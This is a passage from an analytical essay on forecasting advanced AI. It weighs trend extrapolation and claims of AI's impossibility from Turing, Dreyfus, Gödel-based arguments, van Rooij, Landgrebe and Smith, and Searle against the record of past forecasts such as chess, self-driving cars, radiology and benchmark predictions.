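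Alexander first asks how new the paradigm would have to be, and lists the discoveries behind today's models as branches of an evolutionary tree. Neural networks date from the 1950s, networks with several layers from 1967, modern deep learning from 2010 and the transformer from 2017. He thinks advanced AI will almost certainly use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Sceptics such as LeCun usually say the field went wrong with language models, a recent branch.

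Alexander then uses Lindy's law to estimate when another advance of the same size will come. If T years have passed since the last one, the chance that the next comes within t years is t/(T + t).

| Size of advance needed | Years since the last one | Years until a 25% chance | Years until a 50% chance | Chance of waiting over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9 | 3 | 9 | 23% |
| Deep learning | 16 | 5 | 16 | 35% |
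| Multi-layer networks | 59 | 20 | 59 | 66% |

Alexander gives the 25% and 50% figures in the first two rows, and points out that a 25% chance within three to five years is little reason to relax. The last column gives sceptics more support. If the missing advance is as large as deep learning, the same rule gives about a one-in-three chance that it will take more than thirty years. The wait is also long if the field needs to go back to the 1960s, so the argument depends heavily on Alexander's claim that it doesn't need to.

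The rule also estimates the wait for the next big advance, which may not be the one that advanced AI needs. If each big advance had a 50% chance of supplying the missing ability, the 25% chance within three years would fall to roughly one in eight. Alexander's list includes a 43-year gap, between 1967 and 2010. He replies that far more people now work on AI, that AI will help them, and that companies already have the computing power to scale up a new idea quickly. He says the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent mostly on scaling.

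Alexander also argues that companies have little reason to gamble on other approaches while language models keep improving with scale. If scaling stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while companies try the alternatives they already have, and then progress to resume from where it stopped. Reasoning models are a partial precedent, since they let OpenAI keep making progress while its base models stalled. But reasoning was added to language models rather than replacing them, and OpenAI already knew how to do it. A few months would be enough only if someone already has a workable idea for the missing ability.

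Alexander shows that even if advanced AI needs a new paradigm, it does not follow that it is distant. A sceptic must also give a reason to think the new paradigm will be hard to find. Alexander gives less support for his further advice to forecast by extrapolating language models even if something else eventually replaces them. That works only if the replacement arrives on time and improves at about the same rate.

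Patel holds both views that Alexander says are compatible. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he repeats that models are less productive at work because they lack basic learning abilities. He calls it "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. He also expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people, by 2030.

### AI as normal technology

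Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, distinguish AI's capabilities from its effects on the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They separate inventing new methods, turning those methods into useful products, and adopting the products. These steps proceed at different speeds, and benchmarks mostly measure progress in methods.

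The main precedent Narayanan and Kapoor cite is electricity. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be held back similarly, by the time organisations need to change and by justified caution where mistakes are dangerous. In a later essay, *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they argued that no level of capability would set off sudden economic effects.

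Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the economy even if a laboratory built advanced AI next year, so their view doesn't imply that advanced AI is distant, though people often cite it as if it did. Their view also weakens one argument that advanced AI is distant. Hanson judged how far AI had to go partly from its small share of the world's income, but if adoption lags capability by decades, that share is weak evidence of what AI can do.

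Anthropic's workforce offers evidence on both sides. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Staff produced more code and closed more sales as they adopted new tools. They adopted them much faster than factories adopted electricity, though Anthropic makes the tools and has unusual reasons to use them. But human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

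Freelancing seems to show a similar mix of change and continuity. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, written with Upwork and published in November 2026, found that demand was shifting between types of work, while AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Most of the Remote Labor Index projects came from Upwork, so it is a good place to look for the effects of rising scores on the index.

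Hong and colleagues accept that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They attribute the gap to the benchmarks, which favour tasks that are easy to mark and which developers sometimes train for. Patel attributes it to missing abilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor to the pace of human institutions. All three explanations could be partly true. Slow economic change is a sign that advanced AI is far away if the cause is that models can't learn on the job, but not if the cause is slow institutions. If learning on the job is the obstacle, the economic effects could arrive quickly once models can do it.

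Precedents such as electricity are a better guide to today's AI than to advanced AI, because electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them. An AI that did nearly all cognitive work as well as experts could plan a company's reorganisation, write the new procedures and check other systems' output, a task Anthropic's staff are now short of time for. Legal changes, physical construction and gaining people's trust in machines would still take time.

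### A debate in November 2026

On 27 November 2026, Patel published a discussion between two forecasters who follow the same evidence closely. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario describing a rapid rise to superhuman AI. Ege Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) writes that he had expected a debate, but the two agreed on much more than he thought they would.

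Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement, would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil's estimate is equivalent to odds of one to four, so a single piece of evidence four times as likely if this happens as if it doesn't would raise his estimate to 50%. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan.

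Neither of them disputes that AI has improved enormously or that the improvement can be measured. They differ over the third premise, about causes, because Kokotajlo is more confident that AI research will feed on itself. An earlier discussion on Epoch AI's podcast, between Erdil and the forecaster Matthew Barnett, centred on the fourth premise. Erdil expected AI to take more than thirty years to transform the economy, and Barnett expected ten to fifteen. They disagreed about whether the basic abilities needed to act in the world are much harder to build than specialised intelligence, and someone who thinks they are will not change their view much when AI proves another theorem.

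Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, he put AGI about three decades away, or around 2055. Full automation is probably harder than AGI because it includes physical work, so his forecast seems to have moved at least fifteen years earlier in less than two years. Advanced AI, which only has to do cognitive work, could come before 2040. Erdil is still the more sceptical of the two, but he no longer thinks advanced AI is many decades away.

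Some of their predictions can be checked soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop, and control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected laundry folding by 2022.

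## What a trend can show about claims of impossibility

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about dates, but neither doubts that machines could one day do all human work. Alan Turing answered people who did doubt it, before the field of AI had a name. Turing (1950) discussed what he called "arguments from various disabilities", in which critics grant that machines can do everything mentioned so far but insist that nobody will ever make one do some further thing, X. His examples of X included learning from experience, using words properly, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new.

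Critics usually offered no support for these statements, so Turing guessed where they came from. He thought people see thousands of machines in a lifetime, each useless for anything even slightly different from its one narrow job, and conclude that machines must always be like that. Turing attributed many of these limitations to small memories. Until shortly before he wrote, a machine that could store even a thousand digits was very rare.

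He saw this as a bad induction from observed cases to a general rule. He warned that human works and customs are poor material for induction unless they are examined across a great many times and places. His example was that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

The same charge applies to people who extrapolate AI progress, since they too are generalising about human works, from one technology over a decade or two. Someone in 1976 who had watched the airspeed record rise for seventy years and expected it to keep rising was reasoning like the English child. But the charge is more serious for claims that reach further. A forecast for the next two years covers a few more machines of a familiar type, while a claim that machines will never do something, based on the machines of the day, extends a flat line to every machine that anyone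 will ever build.

In his case for thinking machines, Turing pointed out that a digital computer with enough memory and speed, and the right program, can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. This is a reason to think that computers could in principle do a great deal, whether or not they have been improving. But it does not show when they might do it, or whether they could do everything a brain does.

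Whether progress can count against an impossibility claim depends on what the claim rules out.

| Type of claim | What would answer it | What progress can do |
|---|---|---|
| Task claim: no machine will ever do this | One machine that does it | Refute the claim |
| Limit proof: mathematics or physics rules it out | A fault in the proof or its premises | Help to reveal a fault, or reduce confidence in the proof |
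| Claim about understanding or consciousness | A philosophical argument | Perhaps nothing |

### Dreyfus's tasks

Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to climbing a tree to reach the moon, but he also made claims that a machine's performance could refute. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) divides intelligent activity into four areas. Dreyfus thought digital computers could manage rote association, such as word-by-word translation, and simple formal problems, such as draughts. He called activities that depend on unstated context "totally intractable". He thought computers could do little with complex formal problems such as chess, which have exact rules but too many possibilities to search.

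His main reason was that people keep an indefinite range of facts at the edge of their awareness and notice when one becomes important. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but a recent quarrel between the jockey and the owner may also matter. A program would never finish checking every fact of this kind, but if it ignored them, it would sometimes miss the one that decided the race.

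Dreyfus listed eight tasks in the two areas where he expected computers to do badly. Two of the tasks, complex combinatorial problems and problems that need insight, are too vague to score. The table shows the other six.

| Task | Dreyfus's view in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing riddles | Intractable | Chatbots do it |
| Translating in context | Intractable | In everyday use, though in 2023 Levermore and Alexander did not yet rate it equal to a fluent amateur |
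| Recognising varied and distorted patterns | Intractable | Neural networks do it |
| Playing chess and Go | Possible to a small extent | Machines beat the world chess champion in 1997 and Lee Sedol at Go in 2016 |
| Proving theorems where no procedure settles every question | Possible to a small extent | AI proved major open results in 2026 |
| Finding complex patterns in noise | Possible to a small extent | AI matched typical humans at transcribing accented speech in noisy places in 2022 |

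Hubert Dreyfus was first embarrassed over chess. In 1965 he reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten the best-known program five years earlier, and that no program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 he lost to a program by Richard Greenblatt, according to *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017). Hoekenga recounts in *Mind over Machine* that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, on 11 May 1997.

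Dreyfus was partly right. He argued that people do not think by following explicit rules, and that programs built from such rules would soon stall. The programs that later recognised images and translated well were neural networks, which learn from examples. Dreyfus quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's suggestion that such tasks might need a computer that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". He was wrong to expect that this computer would not be digital, since neural networks run on digital chips. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical process, including those in the brain, but thought the calculation would take far too long.

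That made Dreyfus's claim depend on the speed of computers, which he hardly discussed. Papert (1968), an AI researcher at MIT, complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from "the puny machines of the first decade" without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity could do. He also accused Dreyfus of treating the failure of one method as proof that no method would work. Both inferences are cases of the induction that Turing had criticised.

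### Counting the "nevers" that fell

People often answer a new task claim by listing old ones that turned out false. The rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, turns such a list into a probability. Suppose that every task claim of a certain type has the same unknown chance of falling within sixty years, and that before seeing any evidence we consider every value of that chance equally likely. If s out of n such claims have fallen, the probability that the next one will fall is

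(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no evidence, this gives one half. Dreyfus's list suits the calculation because he wrote it in advance, but the result depends on how strictly we score the list.

| Scoring of Dreyfus's list | Fallen | Chance for the next claim |
|---|---|---|
| Six clear tasks, all done | 6 of 6 | 88% |
| The same, with translation still open | 5 of 6 | 75% |
| All eight tasks, with the two vague ones open | 6 of 8 | 70% |
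| One case for each successful method | 2 of 2 | 75% |

The last row allows for the six cases not being independent. Fast search beat Kasparov, and neural networks played a large part in most of the other cases, so we may have seen two surprises rather than six.

A list of claims compiled afterwards makes the calculation unreliable. Suppose that critics claimed 50 tasks were impossible and 20 of those claims have been proved wrong. The rule gives a probability of 21/52, or 40%, that the next claim will be proved wrong. Someone who remembers only the 20 failed claims will calculate 21/22, or 95%, and would get the same result if critics had made 1,000 claims and 980 still held. People can also remember old claims as more extreme than they were. A speaker in an interview published by Web of Stories recalls Dreyfus arguing that a computer would "never be able to play chess", which is stronger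 than what he wrote in 1965. Using Dreyfus's list also involves some selection, because people remember him partly for losing that game of chess.

Even the 88% figure is little help in predicting when a machine will do the next task. Machines took more than thirty years to master chess and fifty to master Go, so someone could accept the figure and still think the next task is decades away. The figure also applies only to claims that resemble those on the list. One such claim is that no machine will ever learn a job as well as a new employee, since an employer could check it. Claims about enjoying strawberries are not like this, and Turing suspected that many arguments from disabilities were disguised arguments about consciousness.

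### Gödel's theorem and human mathematicians

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. For any such set, he showed how to construct a statement that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this statement". Consistent rules cannot prove it, so it is true.

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument from 1989. A machine that proves theorems follows a set of rules, and it cannot prove the Gödel statement for those rules. Lucas and Penrose held that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true. Since every such machine has a Gödel statement, they concluded that no machine can match a human mind.

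Some people argue from Gödel's theorem that machines can't match human minds, because a mathematician can see that a statement is true when a given machine can't prove it. Turing replied to a version of this argument in 1950. He wrote that critics had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that human minds have no such limits. He added that a person can outdo only one machine at a time in this way, and another machine might be cleverer than that person. A later objection is that the mathematician can know the statement is true only by knowing that the machine's rules are consistent, and nobody could hope to establish that for rules as complicated as those of a large AI model.

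AI's mathematical results in 2026 do not refute Lucas and Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 is a very long derivation within formal rules, which the theorem allows. But their argument does not rule out advanced AI either, because a machine that could never prove its own Gödel statement could still do nearly everything that mathematicians are paid to do.

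### A proof about learning from human behaviour

A more recent proof, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), concerns how long learning takes. The paper accepts that thinking is a form of computation and that some program could behave as people do, but argues that nobody can find such a program by machine learning in a realistic time.

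1. An imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can collect error-free examples of what people do in different situations and use any learning method, present or future.
2. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than a fixed size, that behaves in a human way slightly more often than chance. The learning method doesn't even have to succeed every time.
3. A different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, supplies strings of digits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a huge family of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.
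4. Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. If the best one beats chance, a perfect predictor exists. If none does, there isn't one.
5. The learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. If no fast solution to that problem exists, neither does the learning method.

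The requirement in the second step is

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B_s is the set of things people might do there, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and n is the length of the situation's description. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n.

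Intractability matters because larger computers hardly help. If a problem takes 2^n steps, a computer doing a billion steps a second needs about 13 days when n is 50 and 40 trillion years when n is 100. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore deny that impressive chatbots are evidence against their result. They call such systems "decoys" that seem human only in undemanding tests, and they expect them to stop seeming human in more complex situations. In later work, van Rooij and Guest warn against treating AI systems as theories of the mind, partly because, they argue, such systems cannot scale.

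Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the second step and the fourth. In the second step, Ingenia's method has to learn from human behaviour, which is highly structured. For instance, a person's chess moves nearly always obey the rules of chess. In the fourth step, the method has to learn from whatever strings and labels Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which need not resemble anything people do. A method could exploit the structure in human behaviour and fail completely on arbitrary strings.

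If Ingenia's method must work on arbitrary data, the proof is valid, but it shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of its type can be hard, even though that one may be easy.

Guerzhoy also used a past success of AI to argue against the proof. Replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, leaves the mathematics unchanged. Learning to label the photographs should therefore be intractable too, but a neural network did it well in 2012. The same proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. The 2012 success shows that the proof has a faulty step, though not which one. This is the most direct way that progress can count against a proof of AI's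 limits.

Guerzhoy does not claim to show that human behaviour is learnable. A repaired proof would need to define "human-like" mathematically and allow for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others, which makes certain networks good at images. A critic could point to behaviour that no method can learn, such as messages encrypted with a secret random key, but nobody needs AI to predict those.

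Even a repaired proof might not rule out advanced AI, because Ingenia's program has to behave like a person, whereas advanced AI only has to do the work well. AlphaGo, for example, beat Lee Sedol partly with moves that no expert would have played.

People who cannot check a proof that AI is limited can still use the trend as evidence about whether the proof is sound. Suppose someone is 90% sure that it is, and thinks the past decade's progress was five times as likely if the proof is unsound as if it is sound. Dividing the 9:1 odds in the proof's favour by five gives 9:5, or about 64%. This is a reason to look harder for a mistake, but it does not show that there is one.

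### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is impossible because it could only be built by emulating the human brain and nervous system in software, which can't be done. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts what it will do, they say, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system such as the brain. They add that no machine will ever match even a crow's general intelligence.

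Landgrebe and Smith distinguish this mathematical impossibility from the technical impossibility of things engineers cannot do yet. Their example of a technical impossibility is controlled nuclear fusion that gives out more energy than it takes in. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy from fusion than its lasers delivered to the fuel, though far less than the whole installation used. Engineering progress of this kind could not overcome a mathematical impossibility. Landgrebe and Smith think modelling the brain would take a discovery even more far-reaching than calculus, and they compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

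The comparison with perpetual motion machines is weak in one respect, because nobody has ever found such a machine in nature, while every human brain is a physical system with human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith agree that brains obey the laws of physics, so they need to show that computers in particular cannot do what brains do. They rely on the premises about emulation and prediction to show this.

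Both premises are open to doubt. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without emulating his brain, so a machine can at least sometimes match a human ability in a different way. Landgrebe and Smith consider such alternatives for general intelligence and reject them. A weather model cannot predict whether it will rain in London in three months, but it can simulate realistic weather for that period. Similarly, a program might hold a sensible conversation without being able to predict what any particular person would say. In a review of the book, Simon (2023) observes that imperfect computer models are arguably our best tools for coping with hurricanes.

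University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), which announces Landgrebe and Smith's book, concedes that sceptics were wrong about space flight. Landgrebe and Smith say audiences often compare them to Dreyfus, and they reply that he relied on philosophy, whereas they rely on mathematics. But this reply only helps where the mathematics supports the conclusion without further assumptions, and the claim that intelligence requires emulation is not a theorem.

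The book also makes a claim that can be tested against progress, in a section that explains "why conversation machines are doomed to fail". ChatGPT came out three months after the book's announcement. Chatbots may still fall short of the mastery of language that Landgrebe and Smith have in mind, but they converse far better than a reader of that section would have expected. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* has the same core argument in its second edition (2025).

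### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the rulebook prescribes, and passes them back. The rulebook is so good that the answers could have come from a native speaker, but the man understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what this man does, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

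Many critics reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system of man, room and rulebook understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and still wouldn't know what the characters mean. Critics answer that his head might contain a second understanding that he isn't aware of. Philosophers still disagree.

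Better answers from the room cannot settle this dispute, because Searle assumed from the start that its answers were perfect. He could accept that AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis and would soon do every office job, and still deny that it understood anything. Landgrebe and Smith take a similar position on consciousness. They hold that a computer, whatever it can do, has a mind only in the sense that observers attribute one to it, just as a banknote is worth a dollar only because people treat it as money.

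Turing answered an earlier argument of this type from the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same is true of other people. He said we avoid the problem with "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagined an examiner asking the machine why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day rather than a winter's day. He thought most people would accept that the machine was thinking if it kept giving sensible answers.

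Advanced AI is defined by what a machine can do, so Searle's argument doesn't show that it is impossible or even distant. The argument becomes relevant when a critic predicts, as Searle did not, that AI will fail at some task because it does not understand. That is a task claim, and one success refutes it, as happened to LeCun's claim about the object on the table. A critic who then says that the machine did the task without understanding it has abandoned the prediction and is making only a philosophical claim.

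In Searle's view, a machine is just as likely to give perfect answers without understanding as with it, so by Bayes' rule those answers don't change the odds that it understands. Turing considered such answers the same kind of evidence that we have about each other's minds.

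## How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts can be checked over time, unlike the question of whether the man in Searle's Chinese room understands Chinese. People have extrapolated AI progress since the late 1950s, so many of the dates they predicted have passed. Some predictions were far too early and others far too late.

Which error looks more common depends on who collects the forecasts. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists only forecasts that failed or are still open. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the most prominent public predictions, and by September it had judged one right and four wrong. Todd, by contrast, compared forecasts from company leaders, experts and forecasting panels with 18 months of progress and concluded that almost everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. A single hit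 rate is therefore less useful than knowing what each forecaster projected, from what data, and how far off the date was.

### Simon and Newell

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. They expected that within the same ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. They also thought that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

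Simon and Newell's main evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program they had written with Cliff Shaw. It had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work of logic. They said of thinking machines that "their ability to do these things is going to increase rapidly". This was an extrapolation, but it included no scale for measuring ability and no rate of improvement. Nobody had yet rated a chess program, and the step from proving known theorems to beating the world chess champion was a guess.

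A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. The theorem came in 1996, when a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. Both achievements took nearly four times as long as Simon and Newell had allowed.

In 1965 Simon made the much broader forecast that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions marks it as falsified in 1985, and it has still not come true more than sixty years after he made it.

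### Chess ratings and Levy's bet

In 1968, the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie each bet the Scottish chess champion David Levy £250 that a computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Others joined them later. Levy won the bet in 1978 when he beat Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day, 3.5 to 1.5. He finally lost a match to a program called Deep Thought in 1989.

By then chess had a record of measurements on a fixed scale, which Simon and Newell had lacked. A chess rating summarises a player's results against other rated players. Someone rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them, whether the two are beginners or masters.

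| Year | Program | Approximate rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Mac Hack | 1,500 |
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | 2,050 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2,250 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2,550 |

A straight line from Mac Hack's rating to Belle's rises by about 47 points a year. The best human players of 1983 had ratings of around 2,700, so a forecaster who extended the line that year would have expected a computer champion in about 1993, four years too early. Part of the error came from the rise in human ratings, since Garry Kasparov's was close to 2,800 when he lost. The same line puts the best program of 1978 slightly above 2,000, well short of Levy's rating of about 2,300, but nobody could have drawn it in 1968, when programs had barely begun to play in tournaments.

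The trend was known to come from faster computers, which let chess programs look further ahead. Ken Thompson, who built Belle with Joe Condon, made versions of the program play each other, each looking one half-move further ahead than the last. At moderate depths, an extra half-move added about 200 rating points and took roughly six times as much computation, or 2.6 doublings. Computers doubled in speed every 18 to 24 months, so programs gained a half-move every four or five years, or 40 to 50 points a year. A forecaster who knew this had reason to expect the trend to continue for as long as computers kept getting faster.

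Growth in computing is not enough on its own to predict what AI will be able to do, though. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that he was "confident that this exponential growth" would lead to computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. He had measured the growth carefully. He estimated that matching a human brain would take about ten trillion calculations a second, and the fastest supercomputers passed that speed by 2002, but computers still lacked humanlike abilities in 2010. Moravec had to assume how much ability extra speed would add, because he had no measurements of it like the ones chess programmers had made for their game.

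### Driverless cars

In March 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle could most quickly cross about 230 kilometres of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles set out, and the best travelled about 12 kilometres. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a new desert course of 212 kilometres.

Between those two races, the best distance grew almost 18-fold, doubling every four and a half months. American drivers cover roughly 130 million kilometres for every death on the road, which is another 19 doublings. Someone extrapolating at the same pace would have predicted that driverless cars would go that far without a failure by early 2013.

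The calculation is oversimplified, but it shows what the races left out. The desert courses had no pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming traffic. A car that handles an ordinary road well still has to cope with events that occur once in a million kilometres, and engineers cannot learn much about those from a seven-hour race.

In September 2012, Sergey Brin of Google said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

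Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in suburban Phoenix in October 2020, three years after the date Brin gave. By the middle of 2025 its cars had covered 160 million kilometres without a driver. Tesla began a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car. In 2026 people in several American and Chinese cities can hail a driverless taxi, but human drivers still make the overwhelming majority of journeys.

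Brin was wrong by a few years about when cars could drive themselves in at least some places, while people who expected driving jobs or private cars to disappear by 2020 were wrong by much more. A taxi company has to map each city, satisfy its regulators and pay for the vehicles, and a better driving program helps with only part of this.

### Hinton's advice to radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at a conference in Toronto in 2016, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

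Hinton had good data, but it came from photographs rather than medical scans. In the main image-recognition contest, the winning program's error rate had fallen from 26% in 2011 to under 4% in 2015. He expected the same method to work on medical scans, and to a large extent it did. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, radiologists who used AI to screen for breast cancer found at least as many cancers as pairs of radiologists working without it, and did 44% fewer readings. Hospitals can now choose from hundreds of approved programs, but most of them look for only one or a few conditions, while a radiologist has to notice any condition the scan shows.

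AI Forecast Ledger lists Hinton's forecast as a miss under the heading "Radiologists obsolete". The forecast was plainly wrong about jobs. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology, more than 1,200. Besides reading images, radiologists decide which scans to take, discuss results with other doctors and carry legal responsibility for the diagnosis. Demand for scans has also grown. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

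Hinton's forecast combined two claims in a single sentence, and it was partly right about ability but wrong about employment. Programs became better at interpreting images fairly quickly, but a student who took his advice in 2016 would have avoided a profession that was still short of staff a decade later.

### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

Since about 2021, forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake of underestimating progress. In August of that year, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict what the best scores on four AI benchmarks would be at the end of June 2022.

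| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, school competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising pictures altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH result surprised the forecasters most. The best score was about 7% when they began, and they expected the odds of solving a problem to roughly double in a year. Instead the odds rose 13-fold, bringing the score to about 50%, a level they had not expected until 2025. MATH was only a few months old, so they had almost no trend to extend. The gain came largely from Minerva, a language model that Google had trained further on mathematical text and that wrote out its working. The fourth row shows an error in the other direction. Programs did become harder to fool, but more slowly than the forecasters expected.

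Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made similar errors on a larger scale. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast and debate dozens of questions. About half were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, and the rest were mostly experts in the relevant subjects. The institute later compared their forecasts with what had happened by 2025. The next table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

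| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI achieved it in July 2025. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But better language models caused all four, so the superforecasters made one large mistake, about how fast language models would improve. The participants did not underestimate technological progress in general, since they expected hydrogen from renewable power to get cheaper sooner than it did.

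Todd found the same pattern in a more recent panel's forecasts and in his own. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most of the panel expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April.

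Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue or return to the older rate, so he often put his forecast halfway between the two. This was a sensible response to not knowing which trend was right, but it made his forecasts too low when the faster one continued. He also gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up again.

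Accurate benchmark forecasts do not settle when advanced AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025 benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later. One reason is that a forecaster can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks are a poor guide to real work. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil.

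### The survey of 2,778 researchers

Expert opinion on AI timelines can change quickly. In 2022, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2060. In late 2023, the 2,778 respondents to the largest survey of AI researchers gave 2047. The date had moved 13 years earlier in one year, after moving only one year in the previous six.

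ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, so a large revision is not surprising. But the forecasts for particular tasks changed by only one year on average. Of the forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later. The researchers seem to have revised a general impression. If they had worked out the date for all tasks from their views on each one, the two should have moved together more closely.

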